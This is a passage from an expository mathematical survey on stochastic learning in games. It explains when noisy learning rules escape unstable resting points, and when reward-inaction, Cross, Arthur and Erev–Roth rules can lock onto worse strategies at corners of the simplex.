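| 11 | A, A | 0.396 | −0.215 | 0.182 | (0.598, 0.447) |
| 12 | B, A | 0.480 | −0.298 | 0.182 | (0.618, 0.426) |
| 13 | A, A | 0.557 | −0.221 | 0.336 | (0.636, 0.445) |
| 14 | A, B | 0.485 | −0.150 | 0.336 | (0.619, 0.463) |

In round 10, the mismatch moves the state along the line towards the centre, just as the replicator dynamics would. The first match, in round 11, takes the state off the line. Once S is positive, matches on A are more likely than matches on B. After round 14 their probabilities are 0.286 and 0.205, so S will rise by 0.011 on average in round 15. A single match on B would lower S by 0.133, which would more than undo A's advantage. In these early rounds, the noise is much stronger than the mean motion, and S can easily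 return to zero and become negative. In the long run the mean motion has the larger effect, because it stays in the same direction while the noise partly cancels.

### Why the escape is certain

The linear calculation is exact only when the mean motion is linear, and in the matching game that motion is only approximately linear near the centre. Pemantle sketches a proof that does not need linearity. It compares the position of the state with the noise still to come, which from round n onwards is typically about 1/√n in size.

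After a late round n, the probability that S stays between −1/√n and 1/√n forever is at most about 1/2. While the state is near the centre, the noise in S has variance about 2, so round k raises the expected value of S² by about 2/k². The mean motion always has the same sign as S, so it can only raise this expected value further. From round n onwards, the terms 2/k² add up to about 2/n, but S² is never more than 1/n inside the band. If S were more likely than about 1/2 to stay in the band forever, the expected value of S² would have to exceed that limit.

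Now suppose that S has left the band at the upper end. The mean motion pushes S upwards from here. To bring S back to 1/(2√n), the noise would have to add up to −1/(2√n) or less at some point. The total variance of the remaining noise is at most about 2/n. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of large deviations by their variance, then gives a probability of at most

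(2/n) / (2/n + 1/(4n)) = 8/9.

So with probability at least 1/9, S stays above 1/(2√n) forever, and the state does not converge to the centre. The same applies at the lower end of the band. The probability of never converging to the centre is therefore at least about 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18. This bound is the same in round one thousand and round one billion because the remaining noise and the width of the band shrink at the same rate.

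Paul Lévy's zero-one law completes the proof. It concerns the probability that a run will converge to the centre, given everything that has happened up to round n. As n increases, this probability tends to 1 in the runs that converge to the centre and to 0 in those that do not. Here, the 1/18 chance of not converging to the centre keeps the probability from rising much above 17/18 in late rounds, so it cannot tend to 1. The runs that converge to the centre must therefore have probability zero.

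For other saddle points, the distance from the stable manifold replaces S. Benaim and Hirsch (1995), in *Dynamics of Morse-Smale urn processes*, explain that we have to measure this distance along the unstable directions. Near the saddle point, the mean motion increases the distance at a rate at least proportional to its size. Because a stable manifold is usually curved, step k also adds an error of order 1/k². The errors from round n onwards add up to order 1/n, which is negligible compared with noise of size 1/√n.

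The general theorem appeared in Pemantle's *Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations* (1990). It covers steps of order 1/n and smooth mean motions, and requires noise that pushes sufficiently in all directions. The exact hypotheses are delicate enough that Raimond and Tarrès had to correct a widely used 1996 theorem of this kind in *Non-convergence to unstable equilibriums for continuous-time and discrete-time stochastic processes* (2023).

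Benaim and Hirsch point out that the theorem also holds for steps that shrink more slowly, like 1/nᵃ with a between 0 and 1. The proof is even easier when a is at most 1/2, because the squares of the step sizes then have an infinite sum. The noise still to come is therefore unlimited at every stage, and it carries the state out of any small band around the saddle point without help from the mean motion.

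### Where the process goes instead

In the matching game, only the corners (1, 1) and (0, 0) are left, so players using exponential weights with independent draws learn to match with probability 1. If they start on the line x + y = 1 and use the same step sizes, each corner has probability 1/2 by symmetry. Swapping the names of A and B and then swapping the two players leaves the starting point (x, 1 − x) and the learning rule unchanged, but exchanges the two corners. The replicator dynamics, by contrast, lead from all these starting points to the centre.

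From other starting points, one corner is more likely than the other, but both remain possible. A general theorem in Pemantle's survey shows that the process converges to an attractor with positive probability if the attractor is attainable, meaning that however late the round, the process still has a chance of being close to it. This is again because the noise still to come shrinks. If the state is well inside the region from which the mean dynamic leads to the attractor, and the round is late enough, then in more than half of all runs the remaining noise is too weak to drive it out. Once the process follows the mean dynamic closely enough there, it converges to the attractor.

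In the matching game, both corners are attainable from every interior start because the step sizes 1/n have an infinite sum. Suppose both players begin with a probability of 0.99 for A, so each score difference is ln 99, or about 4.6. If both happened to choose B in each of the first 56 rounds, the score differences would become negative, and the mean motion would then lead to (0, 0). This is extremely unlikely, since both players choose B in the first round with probability 0.0001. Because it is possible, the probability of ending at (0, 0) is small but positive.

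Benaim and Hirsch point out that a learning algorithm that reduces an error function by noisy steps is not, in general, certain to converge to a local minimum, however close to it the algorithm starts, because it may also be able to reach another minimum. People sometimes assume that starting close enough guarantees convergence.

But attainability can fail. Benaim and Hirsch describe urns in which certain colours have probability zero whenever the composition is close to one attractor. Such an urn, if it starts close enough to that attractor, has zero probability of ever moving into another attractor's region.

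## How much noise is enough, and in which directions?

The matching game makes escape easy. The players draw their choices independently, every draw moves both scores, and the noise never fades relative to the step size. Many learning rules lack one of these features, and mathematicians have worked since 1990 on which of them a general theorem needs. Their theorems cover stochastic approximations with step size γ, mean motion F and noise ε:

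x(n+1) = x(n) + γ(n+1) × (F(x(n)) + ε(n+1)),

Each theorem gives conditions under which the process has probability zero of converging to a linearly unstable resting point. Noise is called exciting if it is strong enough, in the right directions, to make this probability zero.

### Noise in every direction, or only in an unstable one

Pemantle's 1990 theorem requires noise in every direction. Specifically, if we take the component of the noise along any direction and replace negative values with zero, the average must stay above a constant b > 0 that is the same for all directions. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this condition unit excitation in *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness*. Benaïm (2016), in *On strict convergence of stochastic gradients*, lists the theorem's other assumptions: steps of 1/n, bounded noise, a twice continuously differentiable F,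 and a hyperbolic resting point, which means that no eigenvalue has real part zero.

The centre of the matching game meets all these conditions. If the state is the two score differences, the noise there is (±1, ±1), with all four sign combinations equally likely. Along a direction (v₁, v₂) of length 1, the average size of the noise is the larger of |v₁| and |v₂|, which is at least 1/√2. Positive values contribute half of this average, so b = 1/(2√2), or about 0.35, works for every direction.

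Brandière and Duflo (1996), in *Les algorithmes stochastiques contournent-ils les pièges ?*, needed much less. The title asks whether stochastic algorithms get round traps, and a trap is a linearly unstable resting point. Brandière and Duflo wanted to check the common belief that a noisy algorithm for minimising a function converges only to local minima. They separated the part of the noise that lies in the unstable directions from the rest. Their Theorem 1 has four conditions:

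- The step sizes have an infinite sum, and their squares have a finite sum.
- Near the resting point, F has a derivative that changes at a bounded rate.
- The average squared length of the noise stays bounded.
- The average length of the unstable part of the noise stays above a positive constant.

The noise no longer has to be bounded or to reach the stable directions, and eigenvalues with real part zero are allowed. If there are several unstable directions, noise in one of them is enough, because the state cannot converge while it is moving away along any of them. *The dynamic system method and the traps* (Brandière, 1998) extends the result to systems in which the noise shrinks but the mean motion does not. Again, noise in one unstable direction is enough.

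If each player learns what every strategy would have earned, independent draws always produce noise along the unstable directions at an interior saddle point of a two-player game. A displacement from the saddle point can grow only because one player's payoffs depend on the other's choices, and the same dependence makes the payoffs fluctuate when the other player draws at random. In the formulas, the noise along an unstable direction would have zero variance only if its eigenvalue were zero, which it is not.

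Noise from other sources can miss the unstable directions altogether. Take the two drivers who each earn 1 for choosing different roads, and suppose that they update on expected payoffs, without drawing at random. In each round they hear the same radio report, which makes road A look better or worse by 1 with equal probability. Let U and W be the drivers' score differences between A and B. Then

U(n+1) = U(n) + (1 − 2y + report)/n,
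W(n+1) = W(n) + (1 − 2x + report)/n.

If U and W start equal, they stay equal forever. The drivers then converge to the mixed equilibrium, just as they would without the reports. They do so even though the reports never become less noisy, because all the noise points along the stable manifold. If even one report reaches only one driver, U and W become different. The larger then keeps growing relative to the smaller, so the drivers can no longer converge to the mixed equilibrium.

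The stable manifold in this example is a straight line, and noise along it never leaves it. Noise along a curved manifold can do so. Consider the mean motion x' = x + y², y' = −y, which has a saddle point at (0, 0) and the stable manifold x = −y²/3. Let the noise act only on y, which is the stable direction, and let the steps be 1/n. If y starts at 0, then y(n+1) is the average of the first n noise terms, and x(n)/n converges to

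x(1) + y(1)²/(1×2) + y(2)²/(2×3) + y(3)²/(3×4) + …

If this limit is not zero, x grows in proportion to n and the state leaves the saddle point. With normally distributed noise, the sum of squares has a continuous distribution, so the probability that it exactly cancels x(1) is zero. The process therefore avoids the saddle point even though Brandière and Duflo's condition fails, which shows that noise in an unstable direction, though sufficient for escape, is not always necessary.

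### Noise that fades or strikes too rarely

In the matching game, let the players again update on expected payoffs and start on the line x + y = 1. In round n, with probability 1/n², a shock raises or lowers player 1's score difference by 1/n. If learning starts in round 2, the probability that no shock ever happens is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

So the players converge to the centre with probability at least 1/2. The noise points in the right direction, but it fades too fast.

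Making the shocks larger does not help. If a shock moves the score difference by 1 instead of 1/n, the noise term ε is ±n with probability 1/n² and otherwise zero, so its variance is exactly 1 in every round. But the probability that no shock ever occurs is still 1/2, so a lower bound on the variance is not enough by itself. This is why Brandière and Duflo require a lower bound on the average length of the noise, which in this example is 1/n and tends to zero.

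If instead the probability of a shock is 1/n, the chance of reaching round N without one is about 1/N, so shocks are certain to keep occurring forever. A theorem that Paul Lévy proved in 1931 about sums of independent terms then implies that Z in the linear escape calculation has a distribution without atoms. This noise is enough to exclude the resting point in that calculation, even if each shock has size 1/n, so that the variance of ε tends to zero.

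### The correction of Brandière and Duflo's theorem

Duflo included Theorem 1 in her 1996 textbook *Algorithmes stochastiques*, and many authors have relied on it. Raimond and Tarrès found three errors in its proof:

- One step uses a result about random sequences whose terms depend only on what has happened so far. The sequence in the proof does not have this property.
- Another step needs the sum of (step size)² × (length of the noise)⁴ to be finite. The theorem assumes only that the average squared length is bounded, which does not guarantee this.
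- A third step misapplies an inequality of Burkholder, which relates the size of a sum of noise terms to the sum of their squares.

The fourth power in the second error comes from the curvature of the stable manifold. When noise moves the state a distance d along a tangent to the manifold, the state ends up about d² away from the manifold. Here d = γ|ε|, so the error is γ²ε². In units of the step size it is γε², and its square is γ²ε⁴. The sum can be infinite if, for example, the steps are 1/n and the noise in round n includes a shock of size √n with probability 1/n. The average square of the shock is 1, as the theorem allows, but each shock adds 1 to the sum, and there are infinitely many shocks.

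These errors leave the theorem without a valid proof, but it may still be true. Raimond and Tarrès replace it with a theorem (their Theorem 2.2.4) that has different conditions and does not imply the old one. They write the noise as c(n) × ε(n), so that it can shrink at a different rate from the step size γ(n). They let α(n) be the square root of c(n+1)² + c(n+2)² + …, which measures the noise still to come.

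| Condition | Pemantle | Brandière and Duflo | Raimond and Tarrès |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise must not be too weak | average positive part at least b in every direction | average length of the unstable part at least b | average squared length of the unstable part at least b |
| Noise must not be too wild | bounded | average squared length bounded | average a-th power of the length bounded, for some a > 2 |
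| Size of the steps | 1/n | squares have a finite sum; noise at least proportional to the steps | squares of c have a finite sum; γ(n+1)² + γ(n+2)² + … at most proportional to α(n) |
| Smoothness of F | two continuous derivatives | derivative changes at a bounded rate | derivative changes by at most a multiple of d^ν over a distance d |

The bound on a power above 2 excludes the rare, large shocks of the previous example, whose average a-th power is n^(a/2−1), which grows without limit. Together with the lower bound on the variance, it also implies Brandière and Duflo's lower bound on the average length. The new conditions on the noise are therefore stricter than theirs, but they allow the noise to shrink faster than the steps. With γ(n) = 1/n, the sum of the later squared steps is about 1/n, so α(n) has to be at least of this order, and c(n) can be as small as n^(−3/2). If all directions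 are unstable, the theorem needs no condition on γ.

For a saddle point, the theorem also limits the errors that noise in the stable directions causes through the curvature of the manifold. With exponent ν, moving a distance d along the tangent causes an error of up to about d^(1+ν). If both γ and c are 1/n and the noise is bounded, the errors from round n onwards add up to about n^(−ν), while the noise still to come is about n^(−1/2), so the errors are negligible only if ν is above 1/2. With steps of 1/n^a, aν has to exceed 1/2, so steps that shrink more slowly require a smoother F. For ν = 1, Raimond and Tarrès note that a bounded average fourth power of the noise is enough to control these errors.

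The paper correcting the theorem gives an incomplete list of eight publications that used the old version. A catalogue entry for the 1996 paper, listed as *Do stochastic algorithms avoid traps?*, shows that papers on bandit algorithms, stochastic fictitious play and reinforcement learning cite it. In such cases, whether the correction makes a difference depends on the noise. If payoffs are bounded and players learn what each strategy would have earned, the noise is bounded. The mean motion of exponential weights is smooth, so ν = 1. Results of this kind can cite the corrected theorem instead.

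Players who see only the payoff of the strategy they chose often divide it by the probability of choosing that strategy, which can make the noise very large. Near an interior saddle point, these probabilities stay away from zero, so the noise is still bounded. A result that assumes only finite variance needs a new argument or an additional assumption.

Raimond and Tarrès repaired the proofs in two papers about reinforced random walks, in which a walker prefers places it has often visited. These cases do not meet the condition on curvature errors. Another of their theorems instead requires the stable directions to attract strongly enough that the state settles quickly near the unstable manifold, the set of paths that lead away from the resting point.

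### Resting points that repel on one side only

All these theorems assume an eigenvalue with positive real part. A resting point can be unstable without one, and then even strong noise may not prevent convergence. Imagine a game for three players in which A pays 1 if the other two make the same choice and −1 if they do not, while B always pays 0. A learner plays against two copies of itself, which choose A with the same probability x. The average advantage of A is

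x² + (1 − x)² − 2x(1 − x) = (2x − 1)²,

so the replicator equation is x' = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)². At x = 1/2 both strategies earn 0, and the mixture is a Nash equilibrium. Below 1/2, x rises towards it. Above 1/2, x rises away from it until everybody chooses A. The eigenvalue at 1/2 is zero.

Suppose the learner uses exponential weights with steps of 1/n. Near the equilibrium, the score difference U has a mean motion of about U²/4, so a path that approaches from below is at about −4/ln n in round n. After a million rounds it is still 0.2 to 0.3 away from the equilibrium, while the remaining noise will typically move it by only about 0.001. The noise is therefore very unlikely to push U past the equilibrium, and the learner converges to the mixed equilibrium with positive probability, even though random draws change U by 1/n in every round.

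Such a point is called a touchpoint. In *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?*, Pemantle (1991) determines when the process can converge to one. He considers an urn in which the next ball is red with probability f(x), where x is the current share of red balls. A touchpoint p satisfies f(p) = p, with f(x) > x on both sides of p. Let k be the limit of (f(x) − x)/(p − x) as x approaches p from below, which is the rate at which the mean motion closes the gap from that side. Whether the share can converge to p depends on whether k is below or above 1/2.

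Without noise, the gap between the share and p shrinks like 1/n^k, while the combined effect of the remaining noise shrinks like 1/√n. If p is 1/2, this effect is typically about 0.0005 after a million draws. With k = 1/4, the gap is then about 0.03, so the noise is too weak to close it, and the share can approach p from below without ever crossing. With k = 3/4, the gap would be only about 0.00003, so the noise would keep pushing the share above p, where the mean motion drives it away, and each crossing has a chance of being final. The share therefore converges to p with positive probability if k is below 1/2 and with probability zero if k is above 1/2.

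The difference f(x) − x has its minimum at p, so unless f has a kink there, the slope of the difference at p is zero and k is zero. The mean dynamics of finite games are smooth because average payoffs are polynomials in the players' probabilities. A one-dimensional learning process with smooth choice probabilities can therefore always converge to a touchpoint.

### Unstable cycles and cooperative dynamics

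A learning process that does not settle at a point might instead follow a cycle of the mean dynamic. Suppose a state moves round a centre at constant angular speed while its distance r from the centre changes according to r' = r(r² − 1). The circle r = 1 is then a cycle, and it is unstable because a small displacement from it grows at rate 2. Benaïm and Hirsch extended Pemantle's argument to such cycles in 1995, and *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999) extended it to normally hyperbolic sets, which paths of the mean dynamic never leave and which lie in a surface from which displacements grow exponentially. Linearly unstable resting points and unstable cycles are special cases.

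Benaïm's Theorem 9.1 again requires noise in every direction near the set. On the circle, the unstable direction is vertical at the top and horizontal at the side, so noise in a single fixed direction would not push the process in the unstable direction at every point. The step sizes may shrink as slowly as 1/(ln n)², but the step size raised to the power ν must become negligible compared with the noise still to come. Benaïm stated the theorem for every ν between 0 and 1, but Tarrès noticed that its proof needs ν above 1/2. The version by Raimond and Tarrès assumes this, and it puts the condition on the variance of the noise instead of its average positive part, which is a weaker requirement.

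For more complicated sets, the surface may be less smooth than F. *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games* (Benaïm and Faure, 2012) therefore proves a theorem for surfaces that have only a continuous derivative. The theorem uses steps of 1/n, so one unit of time runs from round n to about round 2.72n. The proof adds up the noise over one such unit. The sum is roughly normal and about as large as all the noise still to come, so it has a fixed chance of pushing the state far enough from the surface that it probably will not return. The theorem requires the variance of the noise to depend continuously on the state and to stay above a positive constant in every direction, and again requires a bounded moment above the second.

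Benaïm and Faure apply this to cooperative dynamics, in which an increase in one coordinate never slows the growth of another. They also assume that every coordinate influences every other, at least indirectly, and that all paths end up in a bounded region. The process then converges with probability 1 to a set of resting points that are not linearly unstable. If F is real analytic, meaning a power series represents it near every point, the process converges to a single resting point.

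Supermodular games have dynamics of this kind. In such a game, the strategies have an order, and switching to a higher one becomes more attractive when other players choose higher ones. The matching game is an example if A counts as higher than B. Benaïm and Faure study stochastic fictitious play, in which each player gives a slightly randomised best reply to the frequencies of the other players' past choices. In the logit version, player 1 chooses A with probability

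1/(1 + exp(−(2y − 1)/η)),

where y is now the frequency of A in player 2's past choices, and η measures the randomness. The eigenvalues at the centre are −1 + 1/(2η) and −1 − 1/(2η), so the centre is linearly unstable if η is below 1/2. For η = 1/4 they are 1 and −3. The other two resting points are at x = y ≈ 0.979 and x = y ≈ 0.021, and the players converge to one of them with probability 1. If η is above 1/2, the centre is the only resting point, and they converge to it. The general theorem for supermodular games settled a conjecture that Hofbauer and Sandholm had made in 2002.

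### A random starting point in place of exciting noise

Newer work also covers mean dynamics that change over time. *Stochastic optimization with momentum* (2020) proves that algorithms that average past gradients avoid traps, as long as the noise covers enough directions. Other rules have noise that disappears at the saddle point. Randomized coordinate gradient descent, for example, minimises a function by picking one coordinate at random and moving downhill along it. At a saddle point every slope is zero, so the algorithm does not move, whichever coordinate it picks.

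*Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) bases its argument on the starting point instead of the noise. For each sequence of randomly chosen coordinates, the paths that converge to the saddle point must start on a surface that depends on the sequence.

Qiu and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. If the starting point is drawn from a probability density, independently of the noise, the process has zero probability of converging to an unstable resting point. The proof fixes all the random inputs in advance, which makes the process deterministic, although its rule changes from round to round. For almost every sequence of inputs, the starting points that lead to an unstable resting point have measure zero. Averaging over all sequences then gives the result.

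For the drivers with the common radio report, the difference between U and W never shrinks, whatever the sequence of reports. So only starts with U = W lead to the mixed equilibrium, and a start drawn from a density has probability zero of having U = W.

The theorem requires steps that shrink to zero and have an infinite sum. At the resting point, the noise must have finite variance, and the random changes in its slope must have a finite moment of order greater than two. For independent inputs, steps of 1/n are small enough. The noise may vanish or lie in only a few directions. Qiu and colleagues cite training on a finite dataset, where the noise from random sampling cannot cover more directions than there are training examples. The ImageNet dataset has about a million training images, while standard vision models have more than ten million parameters, so the noise cannot cover every direction.

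Each update must also be reversible once the random inputs are fixed. Otherwise a rule could move a whole region of starting points onto the stable manifold in one round, for example by replacing both drivers' scores with their average.

The theorem assumes that each update depends smoothly on the state when the random inputs are fixed. Random shocks to payoffs fit this assumption, but random choices do not. If a player chooses A whenever a random number is below x, a tiny change in x can change the choice and make the scores jump. For players who learn from each other's random choices, avoiding saddle points therefore still depends on exciting noise.

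## Why can noisy learning still get stuck at a corner of the simplex?

The noise that could push learning away from a resting point vanishes at the corners of the simplex. Suppose a player chooses A with probability x and B otherwise. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the variance of the choice is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at x = 1/2, about 0.001 at x = 0.001 and zero at both corners. The theorems for linearly unstable resting points require noise that stays strong near the point, so they do not apply where a player has almost stopped using a strategy.

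This did not harm players of the matching game who learned after each round what both strategies would have earned. Their scores kept changing even when their choices hardly varied, and this drove them away from the corners where they mismatch. A learner who sees only the payoff of the strategy just played lacks this protection, because someone who almost always chooses B almost never learns A's payoff.

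### The reward-inaction rule

Even a single learner with two options can get stuck at a corner. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When Can the Two-Armed Bandit Algorithm Be Trusted?*, describe investors who divide a fund between two traders, A and B, without knowing which is better. A manages a share x of the fund and B the rest. Each day the investors check one trader, A with probability x and B with probability 1 − x. If that trader had an outstanding day, they transfer a fraction γ of the other trader's share to him. Otherwise they change nothing. A has outstanding days with probability p_A and B with probability p_B, independently of the past, and p_A > p_B because A is better.

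Engineers call this rule linear reward-inaction, because success brings a reward and failure brings no reaction. Probability theorists know it as the two-armed bandit algorithm, after the slot machine. Psychologists had used it as a model of learning, with x as the probability of choosing A.

In each round x rises by γ(1 − x) with probability x × p_A and falls by γx with probability (1 − x) × p_B. On average it therefore changes by

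γ × x(1 − x)(p_A − p_B),

which is γ times the replicator equation for a player whose two strategies earn p_A and p_B. Every path of this equation that starts above zero leads to x = 1. The corner x = 0 has the eigenvalue p_A − p_B, so it is linearly unstable. Nevertheless, the learner can end up there.

### The chance of locking onto the worse option

Suppose the learner chooses B for n rounds in a row. Then x cannot rise, and each success of B multiplies it by 1 − γ, so on average x falls to x(1 − γp_B)ⁿ. This is the average probability of trying A in the next round. Summed over all n, these probabilities come to x/(γp_B), which is finite, so there is a positive probability that the learner never tries A again. In that case x tends to zero, even though A is better and trying it has never lowered x.

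Lamberton and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. For a given sequence of successes of B, the probability of never trying A is the product of the factors 1 − x(n), where x(n) is the value of x in round n. The logarithm of each factor is −(x(n) + x(n)²/2 + x(n)³/3 + …). Summed over all rounds, the average of x(n)ᵐ is xᵐ/(p_B(1 − (1 − γ)ᵐ)), which is at most xᵐ/(p_Bγ). Adding up the series gives an average logarithm of at least ln(1 − x)/(p_Bγ). By Jensen's inequality, the average of the product is at least the exponential of its average logarithm, so

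probability of ending at the worse option ≥ (1 − x)^(1/(p_Bγ)).

For p_B = 0.5 and x = 0.5, the bound is 0.5⁴ = 6.25% if γ = 0.5, and 0.5²⁰, about one in a million, if γ = 0.1. It does not depend on p_A, because it counts only the runs in which A is never chosen, so it holds even if A succeeds every time.

The actual probability is much higher, because the learner can also try A several times and then drop it. We can calculate it quite precisely for p_A = 0.75. Consider the quantity exp(−cx/γ) for some number c. A success of A multiplies it by exp(−c(1 − x)) and a success of B by exp(cx), whatever the step size. If c = 0.76, the quantity falls on average in every round, wherever x is, and if c = 0.88 it rises on average. In the end it equals 1 if the learner settles on B and exp(−c/γ) if the learner settles on A. Comparing these final values with the value at the start limits the probability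 of failure from both sides:

| Step size γ | Lower bound of Lamberton and colleagues | Actual probability of ending at B (p_A = 0.75, p_B = 0.5, x = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.25% | 29% to 32% |
| 0.1 | about one in a million | 1.2% to 2.2% |
| 0.05 | about one in a trillion | 0.015% to 0.05% |

Failure quickly becomes rare as the steps get smaller. Lamberton and colleagues prove that its probability tends to zero as γ does, whenever p_A > p_B and x starts above zero. But with a constant step the probability is never exactly zero.

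### Why slowly shrinking steps make matters worse

With shrinking steps the learner can avoid failure, but only if the steps shrink fast enough. If the step in round n is C/(n + C), where C is a constant, then x falls roughly like 1/n^s, with s = Cp_B, while the learner chooses only B. The sum of 1/n^s over all rounds is finite if s is above 1 and infinite otherwise. The learner therefore has a positive probability of never trying A again if C is above 1/p_B, but is certain to keep returning to A if C is at most 1/p_B.

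Lamberton and colleagues prove that the rule converges to the better option with probability 1 if and only if C is at most 1/p_B, which is 2 when p_B = 0.5. Steps of (C/(n + C))^α with α below 1 shrink more slowly and always leave a positive probability of failure. Slowly shrinking steps help the state escape an interior saddle point, but at a corner they reinforce the current choice so strongly that the learner stops exploring.

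Trying A infinitely often does not by itself prevent x from tending to zero, since the learner might try it ever more rarely. The rest of the proof is easiest to see if both options always succeed and C = 1. This is the least favourable case for A because, if we reuse the same random numbers, making A better can only raise x in every round. The rule then behaves like Pólya's urn, in which somebody draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. Suppose the urn contains n balls and a share x of them belong to A. The total variance of all later changes in this share is at most about x/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share tends to zero with probability at most (x/n)/x² = 1/(nx), which is one divided by the number of A's balls. The number of A's balls grows without limit because the learner draws A infinitely often. The probability that x tends to zero, given the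 history so far, therefore approaches zero, and by Lévy's zero-one law x tends to zero with probability zero.

Since p_B cannot exceed 1, a learner who knows nothing about the options can safely choose C = 1, but learning is then slow. Under the mean dynamic, the probability of choosing B shrinks like 1/n^(C(p_A − p_B)). With success rates of 0.75 and 0.5 and C = 1, the exponent is 1/4, so reducing this probability to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

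With C = 2, the exponent in the mean dynamic is 1/2, but some runs converge much faster. If C is above 1/p_A, the learner has a positive probability of stopping trying B altogether, and the probability of choosing B then shrinks like 1/n^(Cp_A), which here is 1/n^1.5. The self-reinforcement that can trap a learner at the worse option also speeds up convergence to the better one, and the mean dynamic describes neither effect.

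Lamberton and colleagues left a small gap at the threshold, where step sequences behave like 1/(p_B × n) in the long run. Some of these sequences allow failure and others do not, and the paper's conditions do not separate the two in every case.

### Cross's rule and players who mismatch forever

Cross's rule extends reward-inaction to any number of strategies and to all payoffs between 0 and 1. A player who earns u from a strategy moves its probability a fraction u of the way towards 1 and multiplies all other probabilities by 1 − u. Reward-inaction is the special case in which a success pays γ and a failure pays nothing. Suppose that strategy j has probability x_j and earns u_j on average. Its probability rises by u_j(1 − x_j) when the player chooses it and falls by u_k × x_j when the player chooses another strategy k. On average the change is

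x_j × u_j(1 − x_j) − x_j × (sum of x_k × u_k over the other strategies) = x_j × (u_j − average payoff).

This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation, which explains Börgers and Sarin's theorem about small steps. With a constant step, however, Cross's rule can get stuck at a corner. Ianni argues in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Throught Reinforcement* that a learning theory should lead players to a strict equilibrium they are already almost playing, and that Cross's rule does not guarantee even this.

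In games, players can get stuck at a corner together. *Perturbed Learning Automata in Potential Games* (Chasparis, Shamma and Rantzer, 2011) studies two players who each earn 4 if both choose A, 3 if both choose B, and 2 if their choices differ. They use reward-inaction with payoffs in place of successes, so a player who earns R moves the probability of the chosen strategy towards 1 by a fraction R × (step size) of the remaining distance. The step size in round k is 1/(kᵛ + 1), with 1/2 < v ≤ 1. If all payoffs are above 1, there is a positive probability that the players repeat their first pair of choices forever, whatever it was. So one may go on choosing A and the other B, although either could earn more by switching alone. In a simulation with v = 0.78, play settles on such a mismatch.

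The reason is the same as for the two traders. With v = 1 and a payoff of 2, the probability of a player's unused strategy falls like 1/k², so these probabilities have a finite sum. The size of the payoffs matters here, not only the differences between them. In the original matching game, a mismatch gives a payoff of 0, so it changes nobody's probabilities. Adding 2 to every payoff leaves the replicator equation the same, because it depends only on differences. But a mismatch now gives a payoff of 2, and the players can go on mismatching forever. We therefore cannot distinguish the two cases from the mean dynamic alone.

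### Two urn rules with different step sizes

Economists have mostly studied a rule that Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed to explain how people behave in laboratory games. Each player assigns every strategy a positive number, its propensity, and chooses each strategy with probability proportional to its propensity. After each round, the player adds the payoff to the propensity of the strategy just played. This is like drawing a ball from an urn with one colour for each strategy, then putting it back along with as many new balls of that colour as the payoff. All payoffs must be positive.

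Brian Arthur proposed a variant in which the player, after adding the payoff, also rescales all propensities so that their total in round n is Cn, for a constant C. The rescaling leaves the current probabilities unchanged but determines how much the next payoff can change them. The step size is one divided by the total propensity, so it is 1/(Cn) under Arthur's rule and one divided by everything the player has earned so far under the Erev–Roth rule.

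Hopkins and Posch (2003), *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two rules in a game where each player earns 2 for choosing U and 1 for choosing D, whatever the other player does. They report that even in this game, Arthur's rule leads to an unstable corner with positive probability if C is below 1. This follows from a more general result in Posch (1997), *Cycling in a stochastic learning algorithm for normal form games*. He also ruled out such failures for two players with two strategies each if C exceeds every payoff.

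We can calculate the probability of one kind of failure exactly for C = 1/2. A player who chooses D in round n multiplies the probability of U by (n/2)/(n/2 + 1) = n/(n + 2). If this probability starts at 1/2 and the player chooses only D, it falls to 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. The probability of never choosing U is therefore

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/6)(1 − 1/12)(1 − 1/20)… ≈ 0.297.

So almost 30% of players never try the strategy that has twice the payoff. Since each player's payoff depends only on their own choices, the probability that both players never try it is about 9%.

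Under the Erev–Roth rule, the propensity of U stays the same while the player chooses D, and the total rises by 1 in each round. The probability of U therefore falls like 1/n. These probabilities sum to infinity, so every player eventually tries U, but this can take a long time. If both propensities start at 1/4, as in the calculation for Arthur's rule, about 8.7% of players have still not tried U after 1,000 rounds, and 1.5% have not tried it after a million.

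All the rules so far differ in how quickly they forget a strategy that the player does not use. Let u be the average payoff of the strategy in use, or its success rate in the case of reward-inaction:

| Rule | Probability of an unused strategy after n rounds | Can the player abandon it for good? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-inaction, constant step γ | falls like (1 − γu)ⁿ | yes |
| Reward-inaction, steps C/(n + C) | falls like 1/n^(Cu) | yes, if Cu is above 1 |
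| Arthur | falls like 1/n^(u/C) | yes, if u is above C |
| Erev–Roth | falls like 1/n | no |

Under the Erev–Roth rule, higher payoffs also make the steps smaller, and the two effects cancel exactly, however much the player earns. In the other rules, the safe values of C depend on payoffs that the player may not know.

Posch (1994), in *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm*, analysed Arthur's rule with C = 1. He noticed that the existing theorems did not cover saddle points at the boundary, because the variance vanishes there, but he conjectured that the process would avoid them too. The game above is a counterexample if we double its payoffs, because doubling the payoffs and C together leaves all probabilities unchanged.

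### What Hopkins and Posch proved

Several published proofs overlooked the problem at the corners. Hopkins and Posch found that Arthur in 1993, and Laslier, Topol and Walliser in 2001, had applied Pemantle's theorem to points where each player uses a single strategy. Rustichini's 1999 proof relied on a theorem that requires a global attractor, a point to which every path leads. The best corner is not a global attractor of the replicator equation, because paths that start on a face without the best strategy never reach it. It does attract all interior paths, but Arthur's rule shows that this is not enough to guarantee that learning settles there. The theorem that Bournez and Cohen rejected as incorrect also concerned a rule of this type.

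Hopkins and Posch emphasise that the earlier conclusions about the Erev–Roth rule were essentially correct and only the proofs were not. Their own theorem holds for any finite game whose payoffs lie between two positive constants, and the payoffs may be random. If all propensities start above zero, the Erev–Roth rule has probability zero of converging to

- a resting point that is not a Nash equilibrium;
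- in a game with two players, a Nash equilibrium that is linearly unstable under the replicator dynamics;
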